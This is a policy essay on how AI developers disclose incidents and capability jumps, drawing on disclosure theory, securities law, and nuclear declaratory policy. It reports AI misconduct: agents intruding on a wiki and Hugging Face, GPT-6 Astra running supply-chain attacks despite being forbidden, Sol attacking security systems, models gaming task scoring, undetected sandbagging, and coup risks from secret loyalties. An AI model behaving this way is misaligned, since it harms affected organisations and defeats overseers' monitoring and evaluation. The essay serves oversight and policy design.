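Developers with scores below some cut-off, *t*, will stay silent. Outsiders will estimate the score of a silent developer by averaging over two groups: the untested, whose models average ½, and those hiding scores between 0 and *t*, which average *t*/2. A developer whose score is exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing or hiding it, so the outsiders' estimate must equal *t*:

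*t* = [*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *t*]

The solution is *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). When *q* is 25%, *t* is one third, so developers that score below one third hide their results. They make up a third of the 75% that ran the test, or 25% of all developers. Another 25% never ran it. Half of all developers are therefore silent, and an outsider has only even odds of guessing correctly whether a given silent developer is hiding a result.

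Even when *q* is only 1%, developers can hide scores below about 0.09. Nine out of ten silent developers would then be hiding a bad result, but an outsider couldn't tell them apart from the one that wasn't.

High scores can also be bad news. A developer worried about regulation might hide high scores on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and the same calculation applies with the scale reversed. Developers can also increase *q* by not checking for bad news.

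Real outsiders often know less than those in Dye's model, who at least know which test they are asking about. OpenAI's directors could not infer anything from silence about a launch they didn't know was planned, and the public had no reason to ask about a German wiki.

### Experiments on silence and misleading truths

People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, silence should have meant a 1. Senders did report most high numbers, but they often withheld low ones. Receivers who heard nothing guessed too high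 on average. They became more sceptical in a version that showed them the true number after every round. Readers of company safety reports rarely get such quick feedback.

Todd Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, or misleading people with true statements, in *Artful Paltering* (2017). In one example, a buyer asks a business owner about next year's sales. The owner expects them to be flat but replies that sales have grown steadily for ten years. More than half of 184 executives surveyed admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations. The research also included six experiments. In simulated negotiations, people who paltered tended to get better terms than people who told the truth, but they were more likely to end up without a deal and to damage their reputations.

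Palterers stressed that their statements were true, while the people they had misled cared about the false impression and thought paltering was especially unethical in reply to a direct question. This gives legislators a reason to put specific questions to a company in writing, since a misleading reply would do the company more harm than a misleading press release. However, the experiments involved bargaining over money, so they show why paltering is tempting, but they don't show how an AI company behaves after an incident.

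### Half-truths and omissions in American law

American securities law treats half-truths and silence differently. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2024, concerned a company that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil for customers. An international rule was about to restrict the fuel's use in ships, but the company did not discuss this in its public filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were using less of its storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that regulations had required the company to warn of such a trend.

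The court held that under Rule 10b-5(b), a main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Only the second child has said something that the missing facts make misleading. The ruling doesn't stop the federal securities regulator from acting against a company that leaves required information out of its filings, and another law still lets investors sue over required facts left out of share offering documents.

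By analogy, OpenAI's silence about the wiki was a pure omission. An announcement that its agents had never misused anyone else's website would have been false, and a list of known incidents that left out the wiki could have been a half-truth. Similarly, silence violates state bans on misleading statements about AI risk only if some other duty requires the company to report. If a report is required, a court or regulator can test what it says.

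### Making omissions harder

A regulator could publish a fixed list of tests and require developers to report every result, including any test they skipped. In Dye's terms, this brings *q* close to zero. In medicine, a full list of trials has exposed selective publication. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what had appeared in journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 favourable trials. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a form that suggested success, and presented only three as disappointing. The researchers could find this because the agency knew about trials that the companies had not published.

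But a fixed list covers only the problems that its authors thought of, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Hardly anyone writing such a list in early 2026 would have included a test for taking over a German wiki. Fixed lists therefore work better for disclosing test results than for disclosing incidents.

Senior managers could also sign a statement that a report includes all the required results and every incident of certain kinds. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their accounts in a similar way. A manager who deliberately left something out would then be personally making a false statement, but the requirement would do much less to prevent omissions that managers don't know about. A manager could have signed in good faith on 6 July, because OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board, even though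 other employees did. The signer should therefore also describe what the company searched and how much of its agents' activity it monitors.

Access to raw records lets outsiders look for omissions themselves. METR's team first received about 285 records of agent runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team reported gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a second set of 1,196 runs that partly overlapped with the first. To test whether the records were complete, the team randomly selected 100 messages from the message board and tried to find the run that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. More reviewers should use this kind of check, because it doesn't rely on the company's description of what it provided.

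Even so, the records were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. On 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms of this review with OpenAI, METR had described what a fuller investigation would require. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run all the models involved, see complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Disclosure may also be hard to follow when a company hands over everything. In a later experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made mistakes that benefited the senders.

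Outside reviewers usually arrive after the harm has occurred, and only if the company invites them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it continuously. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. The evaluator would also know about incidents before the company decided how to describe them, so the company would find it harder to pretend there was nothing to report.

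Such evaluators still depend on the company's goodwill. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR acknowledges that it made some editing and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, although it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is better in one respect, because Anthropic can't veto findings on risks and incidents. A regulator that appointed and paid the evaluators would remove more of this pressure.

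Evaluators also need permission to tell an affected organisation and its regulator about an incident directly, within a few days, without waiting for the company to finish its investigation. Without that permission, an evaluator at OpenAI who learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August could have had to keep it from the Australian government until September.

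## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: when a capability jump must be announced

A rule can set a reporting deadline for an incident like the Medicare breach because the incident happens on a particular day. Staff discover a new ability over days or weeks of testing, and they may disagree about whether the model really has it, so there is no clear date to count from. California's law avoids this problem by requiring a report when a developer deploys a model, not when it learns what the model can do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found that an unreleased model was far better at hacking than its predecessors, and they told people in nearly opposite orders.

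### Mythos Preview: partners and officials before the public

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced it publicly on 7 April. Many Project Glasswing partners also had it for several weeks before the announcement, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic also briefed senior American officials before the launch, including some from the Commerce Department's testing centre and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. A company official told Defense One that involving the government early had been a priority from the start (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, 2026).

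The public may have first learned of Claude Mythos Preview from an accidental data leak. Claw Times, a little-known news site, reported that the leak occurred on 26 March and that cybersecurity shares fell the next day. It also cited an Axios report of 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning officials about large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic officially announced the model nine days after the Axios report, with a system card that gave test results on hacking, weapons, autonomy and behaviour.

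CISA learned what the model could do but could not try it. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was not in the first group to get access and was still waiting in June. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May. The system card had been available for five weeks by the time of the committee's briefing, so members could question the company's executives but got no head start.

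### Astra: a public warning before the evidence

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

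In early August, OpenAI's staff spent a few days testing Astra, and on the evening of 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI told Axios first (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), then published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The statement, which contained no test scores, explained the definition of Critical and announced that OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

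OpenAI published the evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

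OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Sam Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI gave a small group of testers the full hacking functions and planned to extend them to other defenders.

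| Audience | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Reportedly a leak on 26 March, then the announcement and test results on 7 April | A warning without scores on 7 August, then the evidence on 1 September |
| US officials | Private briefings before 7 April | The public warning, unless OpenAI told them earlier |
| Legislators | A committee briefing in mid-May, after the public announcement | The public warning, unless OpenAI told them earlier |
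| Outside users | Access for some partners, weeks before the announcement | Access from 3 September, after the announcement |

OpenAI's order of disclosure was fairer, since everyone learned the main fact within a day. But defenders could do little with a warning that gave no details, and nobody outside the company could check it. OpenAI also had a reason to look careful in August, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks before. Anthropic's order let some defenders start repairs but left everyone else to find out from a leak. A developer could combine the two by publishing the main fact at once and giving defenders and officials the details in private.

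### What Britain's testers added

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, in a simulated internet with the safeguards against hacking switched off, and published its findings on 28 September. Without being asked to, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra still occasionally completed one after the testers rewrote the instructions to forbid attacks on such targets.

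On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its best-aligned model so far, and far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. It cited a test in which Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. The institute also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. For most of September, however, customers had only OpenAI's reassuring result.

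On 1 December the institute published the results of a test of hacking ability on its Zero Energy range, which simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. The testers told each model to take control of the research systems but not how to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The institute had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

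This closely resembles the second condition for the Critical level, so OpenAI's August warning now looks justified. The evidence is limited, though, because the simulated network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The institute also published it late, three months after Astra's release and two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

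### What could trigger a report

Computing power is the easiest trigger to define, and it can apply before training starts. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But computing power doesn't measure what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide each year as better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same computing.

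**Test scores** are closer to what people care about, but they go out of date. Once a model scores 100% on ExploitBench, the test cannot measure further improvement. Developers can also train for a test, deliberately or by letting its answers into the training data.

**A developer's own capability thresholds** describe the danger more directly, though the developer both writes them and decides when a model has crossed them. Anthropic's policy that spring covered four kinds of risk, but not hacking: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Anthropic noted in the system card that the policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. A reporting rule tied to that policy could therefore have missed the model's hacking ability, which was the main concern.

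Thresholds also differ between companies. The UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its hardest short hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general sale, while OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, one level below Critical.

**Expert judgement** can catch what a list leaves out, and the other triggers often depend on it. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is compressing two years of AI progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, but was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. Judgement is also slow, and it is hard to enforce because a regulator can't easily prove that an expert should have been more worried.

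**Fixed dates** are the hardest trigger to dispute. Under its policy, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can tell whether one is late without interpreting a model's test results. But a fast-improving model can become much more capable in six months, so dates work best as a backstop.

Anthropic's policy also shows how easily a disclosure trigger can fail because of its wording. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using the model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke the first rule, because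 some partners already had the model, and that nobody can tell whether it broke the second. The policy did not define public deployment, and it set no deadline for making the determination, so Anthropic could decide when the 30 days began.

### Publishing the fact without the method

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a simpler rule. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor had just vetoed, but both feared that a company could build a world-changing system in near secrecy. Their first proposal in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) was that a company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability. The company would disclose the capability but not how it had achieved it. The federal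 AI Safety Institute could make the announcement and keep the company's name secret.

OpenAI's statement of 7 August 2026 comes close to meeting the rule Kokotajlo and Ball propose. OpenAI published it the day after staff reached their conclusion, and it contained nothing that would help a rival build the same model. Anthropic took much longer to announce Mythos Preview, but the rule might not have sped this up. Under the rule, a company's own safety plan determines which capabilities count as major, and Anthropic's plan did not cover hacking.

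The one real advantage of anonymity is that a company could not use an alarming announcement as advertising. But only a few companies could have built such a model, so journalists would soon guess which one did, and some would guess wrong. Legislators would also have nobody to question. The institute that Kokotajlo and Ball had in mind has since changed its name twice and, on White House instructions, stopped publishing its assessments, so another body would have to take its place.

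### Reporting inside a government project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse gives a more complete design in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which assumes that the US government runs the project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (for example, every quarter), each time effective compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. The list would also name the tests that detect each ability.

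Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A training run with three times as much computing power and algorithms twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's framework called for testing at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Effective compute is a better guide than raw computing power, but outsiders have to trust the developer's estimate of how much its algorithms have improved.

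She would also set the level for reporting an ability well below the level at which the project must pause. Suppose an ability doubles every four months. If the project must report it at a quarter of the pause level, its leaders have about eight months to prepare, compared with four if the project reports it at half.

Setting a reporting level below a pause level works only if the ability grows fairly steadily. In the UK institute's tests on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra would have crossed a reporting level of 20% and a pause level of 80% at the same time. A project can reduce this problem by testing unfinished versions during training, which is a good reason to combine the list of abilities with the steps in effective compute.

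Routine reports could look like today's system cards. For sudden discoveries, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Within the AGI project, an urgent report would go to the board, chosen executive officials, the internal auditors and a team that monitors risk. A similar system might have helped OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when on-call staff saw warnings that its leaders did not understand until much later.

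All these recipients are inside the project or the executive branch. The design would inform the people who can halt a training run, but telling Congress, allies and the public would require separate rules.

### How scoring decides whether a trigger is met

Suppose a law requires a report when a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, roughly a working week. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives three estimates because the model cheated on some tasks, for instance by exploiting how a task was scored instead of doing the work. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

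The company could therefore use the same set of runs to justify reporting nothing or to report a figure almost seven times the trigger. METR did not regard the figures as robust. Cheating is a failure to a customer who wants honest work, but a regulator who worries about hacking has reason to see the ability to defeat the scoring program as part of the danger, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The sensible rule is to publish all three figures and require a report if any of them reaches 40 hours. A report takes little work, and the company can use it to explain why it thinks the highest figure is misleading.

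The second example is a trigger at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. On the day of Astra's release, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the same model at 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

The foundation prefers the standard setup for comparing companies, which is reasonable because it treats them all alike. But a trigger for disclosure should depend on what the model can do in practice. If users can get the higher score with tools that OpenAI provides, the model's practical ability is nearer 99.9%, and a report should be due. The UK institute makes a related point about Zero Energy, where better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results further, so a test score shows only the minimum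 that a model can do.

### False alarms and missed jumps

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it feared misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable at the time. People would learn to ignore such alarms if there were too many of them.

Even a good test produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose developers test 20 models in a year and two of them have a dangerous ability. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will raise, on average, 1.8 true alarms and 1.8 false ones. A regulator can cope with half the alarms being false because it can ask for more tests, but the public can't. An early public notice should therefore make its uncertainty plain, as OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" did well.

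Missing a jump is worse, and it can happen in several ways. The developer may not be looking for the ability because it is on nobody's list. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute believes hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. Testers may also not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately do badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra, when told to underperform in tests, could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not catch Astra doing this uninstructed, but the result weakens any trigger that assumes a low score reflects the model's real ability.

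A developer can also avoid a trigger by not testing. Under Kokotajlo and Ball's rule, the duty begins when a company "first observes" a capability, and under Anthropic's policy, when it "determines" that a model is in scope. Both rules therefore give companies a reason to delay testing. This is harder to detect than withholding test results, which an auditor might find, because a skipped test produces no results.

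### Promises to inform governments

Companies have promised a lot in their safety frameworks, but not very precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from older high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored close to zero on plans to find risks that nobody had yet thought of. Many qualified important commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and several measured risk relative to their competitors, so a danger shared by every company might not count.

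These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI both did more in 2026 than their written rules clearly required, but that gives a government little to plan with. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, but it did not name the agencies, set a date or commit to sharing the results.

### What a usable trigger must specify

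A trigger that a regulator could enforce needs to settle these points in advance:

- the ability, the exact test and its version, and the level that counts
- the setup, including tools, budget, whether safeguards are off, and how to score cheating
- when the developer must run the test, so that it cannot delay finding out
- what happens when the result is unclear
- who hears, in what order, how soon and in how much detail
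- who replaces the test when models have outgrown it

For hacking, a law could require developers to test a model before staff start using it, after every doubling of effective compute, and at least every 90 days. The developer would test with safeguards off and the best tools available, and the highest defensible score would count. If the model reached the level, or the developer's experts could not rule it out, the developer would have to tell its regulator within 24 hours, give allied testing institutes access within three days, and publish a short notice within a week. The notice would state the ability and how sure the developer was, but leave out the method.

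Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to test Mythos Preview's hacking ability before 24 February. If those tests had shown what later tests showed, the public would have heard by about 3 March, five weeks before the announcement and three weeks before the reported leak. The public would have heard about Astra no sooner than it did, unless earlier tests had found the ability before August. But the British institute would have had a right to access the model by 9 August, and American officials would not have depended on OpenAI to decide which agencies were relevant.

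## Stating intentions in public: nuclear declaratory policy and plans for decisive AI capabilities

When a model's owner announces that the model can break into well-defended networks, other governments learn what the owner could do to them, and they will also want to know what it intends. Nuclear-armed states have faced this question for decades, and the United States answers it in tiers. The public hears its declaratory policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2022) defines as its statements about when, how and why it might use nuclear weapons. Allies hear more in private. The most detailed tier is employment guidance, the president's classified instructions on what nuclear plans the armed forces must prepare.

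### The 2022 posture review, level by level

A nuclear posture review sets out an administration's policy on nuclear weapons. The Biden administration sent its review to Congress in classified form in March 2022. It released a one-page fact sheet to the public that week, as ExchangeMonitor's *WH teases Nuclear Posture Review in official one pager* (2022) reported, and released an unclassified version of the review seven months later.

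According to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the public version of the review described deterring a nuclear attack, whether on the country itself or on its allies and partners, as the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons. The United States would consider using them only in extreme circumstances, to defend vital interests. It also promised not to use or threaten to use them against countries without nuclear weapons that belong to and comply with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The public version did not explain how planners choose targets or give details of particular weapons' missions.

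Biden then turned the policy into employment guidance, reportedly in April 2024 (Mount and Kristensen, 2024, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*). Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president must send Congress a report describing the changes to the strategy, plans and options at least 60 days before he implements a changed employment strategy. The defence committees also get a briefing by 15 March every year. The 60-day rule is stricter than the law on covert action, which sometimes lets a president give notice afterwards. But the deadline depends on when he implements the guidance, so he can sign it and wait to report it. Biden's report was dated 7 November 2024, about seven months after he reportedly issued the guidance and two days after the presidential election.

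The Department of Defense's five-page, unclassified *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) reveals more about planning than the Nuclear Posture Review does. Under the strategy it describes, the armed forces must be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously. Every plan for responding to a limited attack must include a way of managing escalation, and planners must keep the ability to strike an enemy's nuclear forces. Day to day, planners aim missiles at the open ocean. The report leaves out the targets and the options, so a rival learns the planners' priorities but can't work out the plans.

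### What allies hear, and what changed in 2026

Allies discuss nuclear policy, planning and exercises in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, usually through their defence ministers. Every NATO member except France belongs, whether or not it has nuclear weapons, and the group decides by consensus. The United States chairs the group's senior advisory body. When the group first met in 1967, it had only seven seats, three of which rotated each year among the smaller allies. The group opened to all the smaller allies in 1979, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026). An AGI consortium that began with a small inner circle could expect similar pressure to widen it.

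NATO claims that its members keep political control of all aspects of its nuclear deterrence through the group, while under the American guidance only the president can decide to use American weapons. Both can be true if allies must agree to a NATO nuclear mission but the president can still act outside NATO. An ally therefore learns a good deal about policy without gaining a general veto over the use of American weapons.

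Very little of this reaches the public. After the ministers met on 18 June 2026, NATO (2026) announced in one paragraph that they had agreed to modernise nuclear capabilities and strengthen planning. UK Defence Journal called this NATO's first nuclear statement in the headline *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*, but *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, by walberque, lists earlier communiqués from 1967 to 2007.

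The Trump administration has chosen to publish less than Biden's did. In March 2026 a Pentagon official told a House subcommittee that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a full posture review (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). In August Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, said the public would not see the review (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

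Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, wanted more options for limited nuclear war and confirmed that declaratory policy would not change. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) interprets these options as more short-range, low-yield weapons, and notes that the officials gave little indication of whether the United States might use such weapons first.

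The public wording can stay the same because it fits either plan. "Extreme circumstances" could mean a Russian nuclear strike or a conventional war that the United States was losing. A statement this broad is hard to break, so people learn little from hearing that it still applies. Legislators can ask for more detail, as Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley did on 24 November when they requested a classified briefing on the review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

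### Arguments over a no-first-use pledge

A state could make its declaration much more precise by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. A slightly looser alternative is a "sole purpose" policy, under which the weapons exist only to deter nuclear use by others.

Supporters of a no-first-use pledge argue mainly that it reassures rivals. In a crisis, a government that fears a nuclear first strike may fire its own weapons before it loses them. If it believes the other side's pledge, it has less reason to hurry and more time to discover that an alarm was false. The country making the pledge may also lose little, since a nuclear-armed rival would probably retaliate against a first strike.

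Opponents want rivals to stay unsure, because uncertainty may also deter non-nuclear attacks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the 2022 review's aim to "complicate an adversary's entire decision calculus", including decisions about starting a conventional war. The review rejected both policies as too risky because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-scale damage. Allies who depend on American protection against a large conventional army might also feel abandoned, and some might build their own nuclear weapons.

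Correll made a different argument for ambiguity in August. He thought a variety of launchers would leave an enemy unsure what weapons were in a region. A state can maintain this ambiguity about its capabilities while still promising not to strike first.

Both sides also have to consider whether states would keep a no-first-use pledge. China has promised no first use since 1964, yet the 2022 review warned that China's growing arsenal could let it adopt limited first use. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

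A politician can also state an intention sincerely and later change his mind. In January 2017, as vice-president, Biden said that the sole purpose of the US nuclear arsenal should be to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*. In 2020 he promised to work to put that belief into practice as president, according to Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, but his administration decided against it in its own nuclear policy review.

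Supporters of a pledge can answer that a state should arrange its forces to match what it has pledged. If it stores warheads away from its missiles, it needs time to prepare a first strike, and satellites may detect the preparations. This makes the pledge more believable, because breaking it would be slow and visible. Without such arrangements, other states have little reason to believe the pledge beyond the reputation of the leader who makes it.

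### What an AGI project could declare

An AGI project would have four main things to declare about a decisive capability: whom it might use it against, what it would never do, who must authorise its use, and how it would share the benefits.

Forethought's draft treaty covers parts of all four. It offers countries that stay outside the project commitments to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI "to violate any country's national sovereignty, or to persecute people on its own soil". To qualify, a country must be in good standing. It must not have tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission, and must not have attacked a member, including by hacking.

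The bargain resembles the American promise to countries that give up nuclear weapons. In both cases, the stronger party has a large say in whether a country has kept its side of the bargain. Under the draft treaty, members would decide this by a two-thirds vote.

The draft makes its commitment only to countries in good standing, although the phrase "any country's" sovereignty suggests that it protects everyone. The other countries are the most likely targets, and they would have no promise to rely on. The draft also doesn't define a violation of sovereignty. Breaking into a ministry's computers would presumably count, but it is unclear whether flooding a country with persuasive messages before an election would.

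The draft is more precise about money. Countries in good standing would divide their 10% of the equity, half of it equally and half by population. Suppose 150 countries qualify and the project makes a profit of $1 trillion. Each country would get about $333 million from the equal half, and one with 1% of the group's population would get another $500 million, for a total of about $833 million. Anyone with access to the accounts could check that payment, but the members would have to agree on what was fair before anyone could check the "fair share" of new resources.

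The draft requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model but has no separate rule for authorising its use as a weapon. Members could approve a deployment for medical research and later disagree about whether they had also approved a cyberattack.

Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants leaders to plan for the world after AGI as soon as the project begins, if not earlier. She wants them to work out in detail how to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She admits this may be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should be willing to put diplomacy ahead of gaining an advantage.

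She also calls for crisis plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the main American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. They would cover a pause in the American project, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen model weights and an internal coup. If the project paused because of an imminent catastrophe, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence that China could verify, and open talks on a treaty. Other plans, such as the response to a threatened missile strike, would be less useful if an adversary read them. A project could publish its aims for the end state and keep most of its crisis plans secret.

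Nuclear declarations mainly address foreign governments, but an AGI project would also have to reassure people in its own country that its leaders would not use it to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought identify three sources of danger: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties in a model, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

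They recommend that developers' rules for their models, and their contracts with governments, forbid AI from helping with a coup. Auditors should look for secret loyalties, and developers should share information about their models' capabilities and their own use of computing power. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and should avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary.

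### What the companies have promised

The leading AI companies have published statements of purpose for years, but these answer the four questions unevenly.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger for helping would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This second promise is unusually specific, but OpenAI itself would judge the other project's values and its chance of success.

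Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been more open about whom powerful AI might be used against. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority over its adversaries and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) called for firm limits on democracies as well, including bans on using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. These essays are good evidence of what Amodei wants, but a coalition of governments would make its own decisions.

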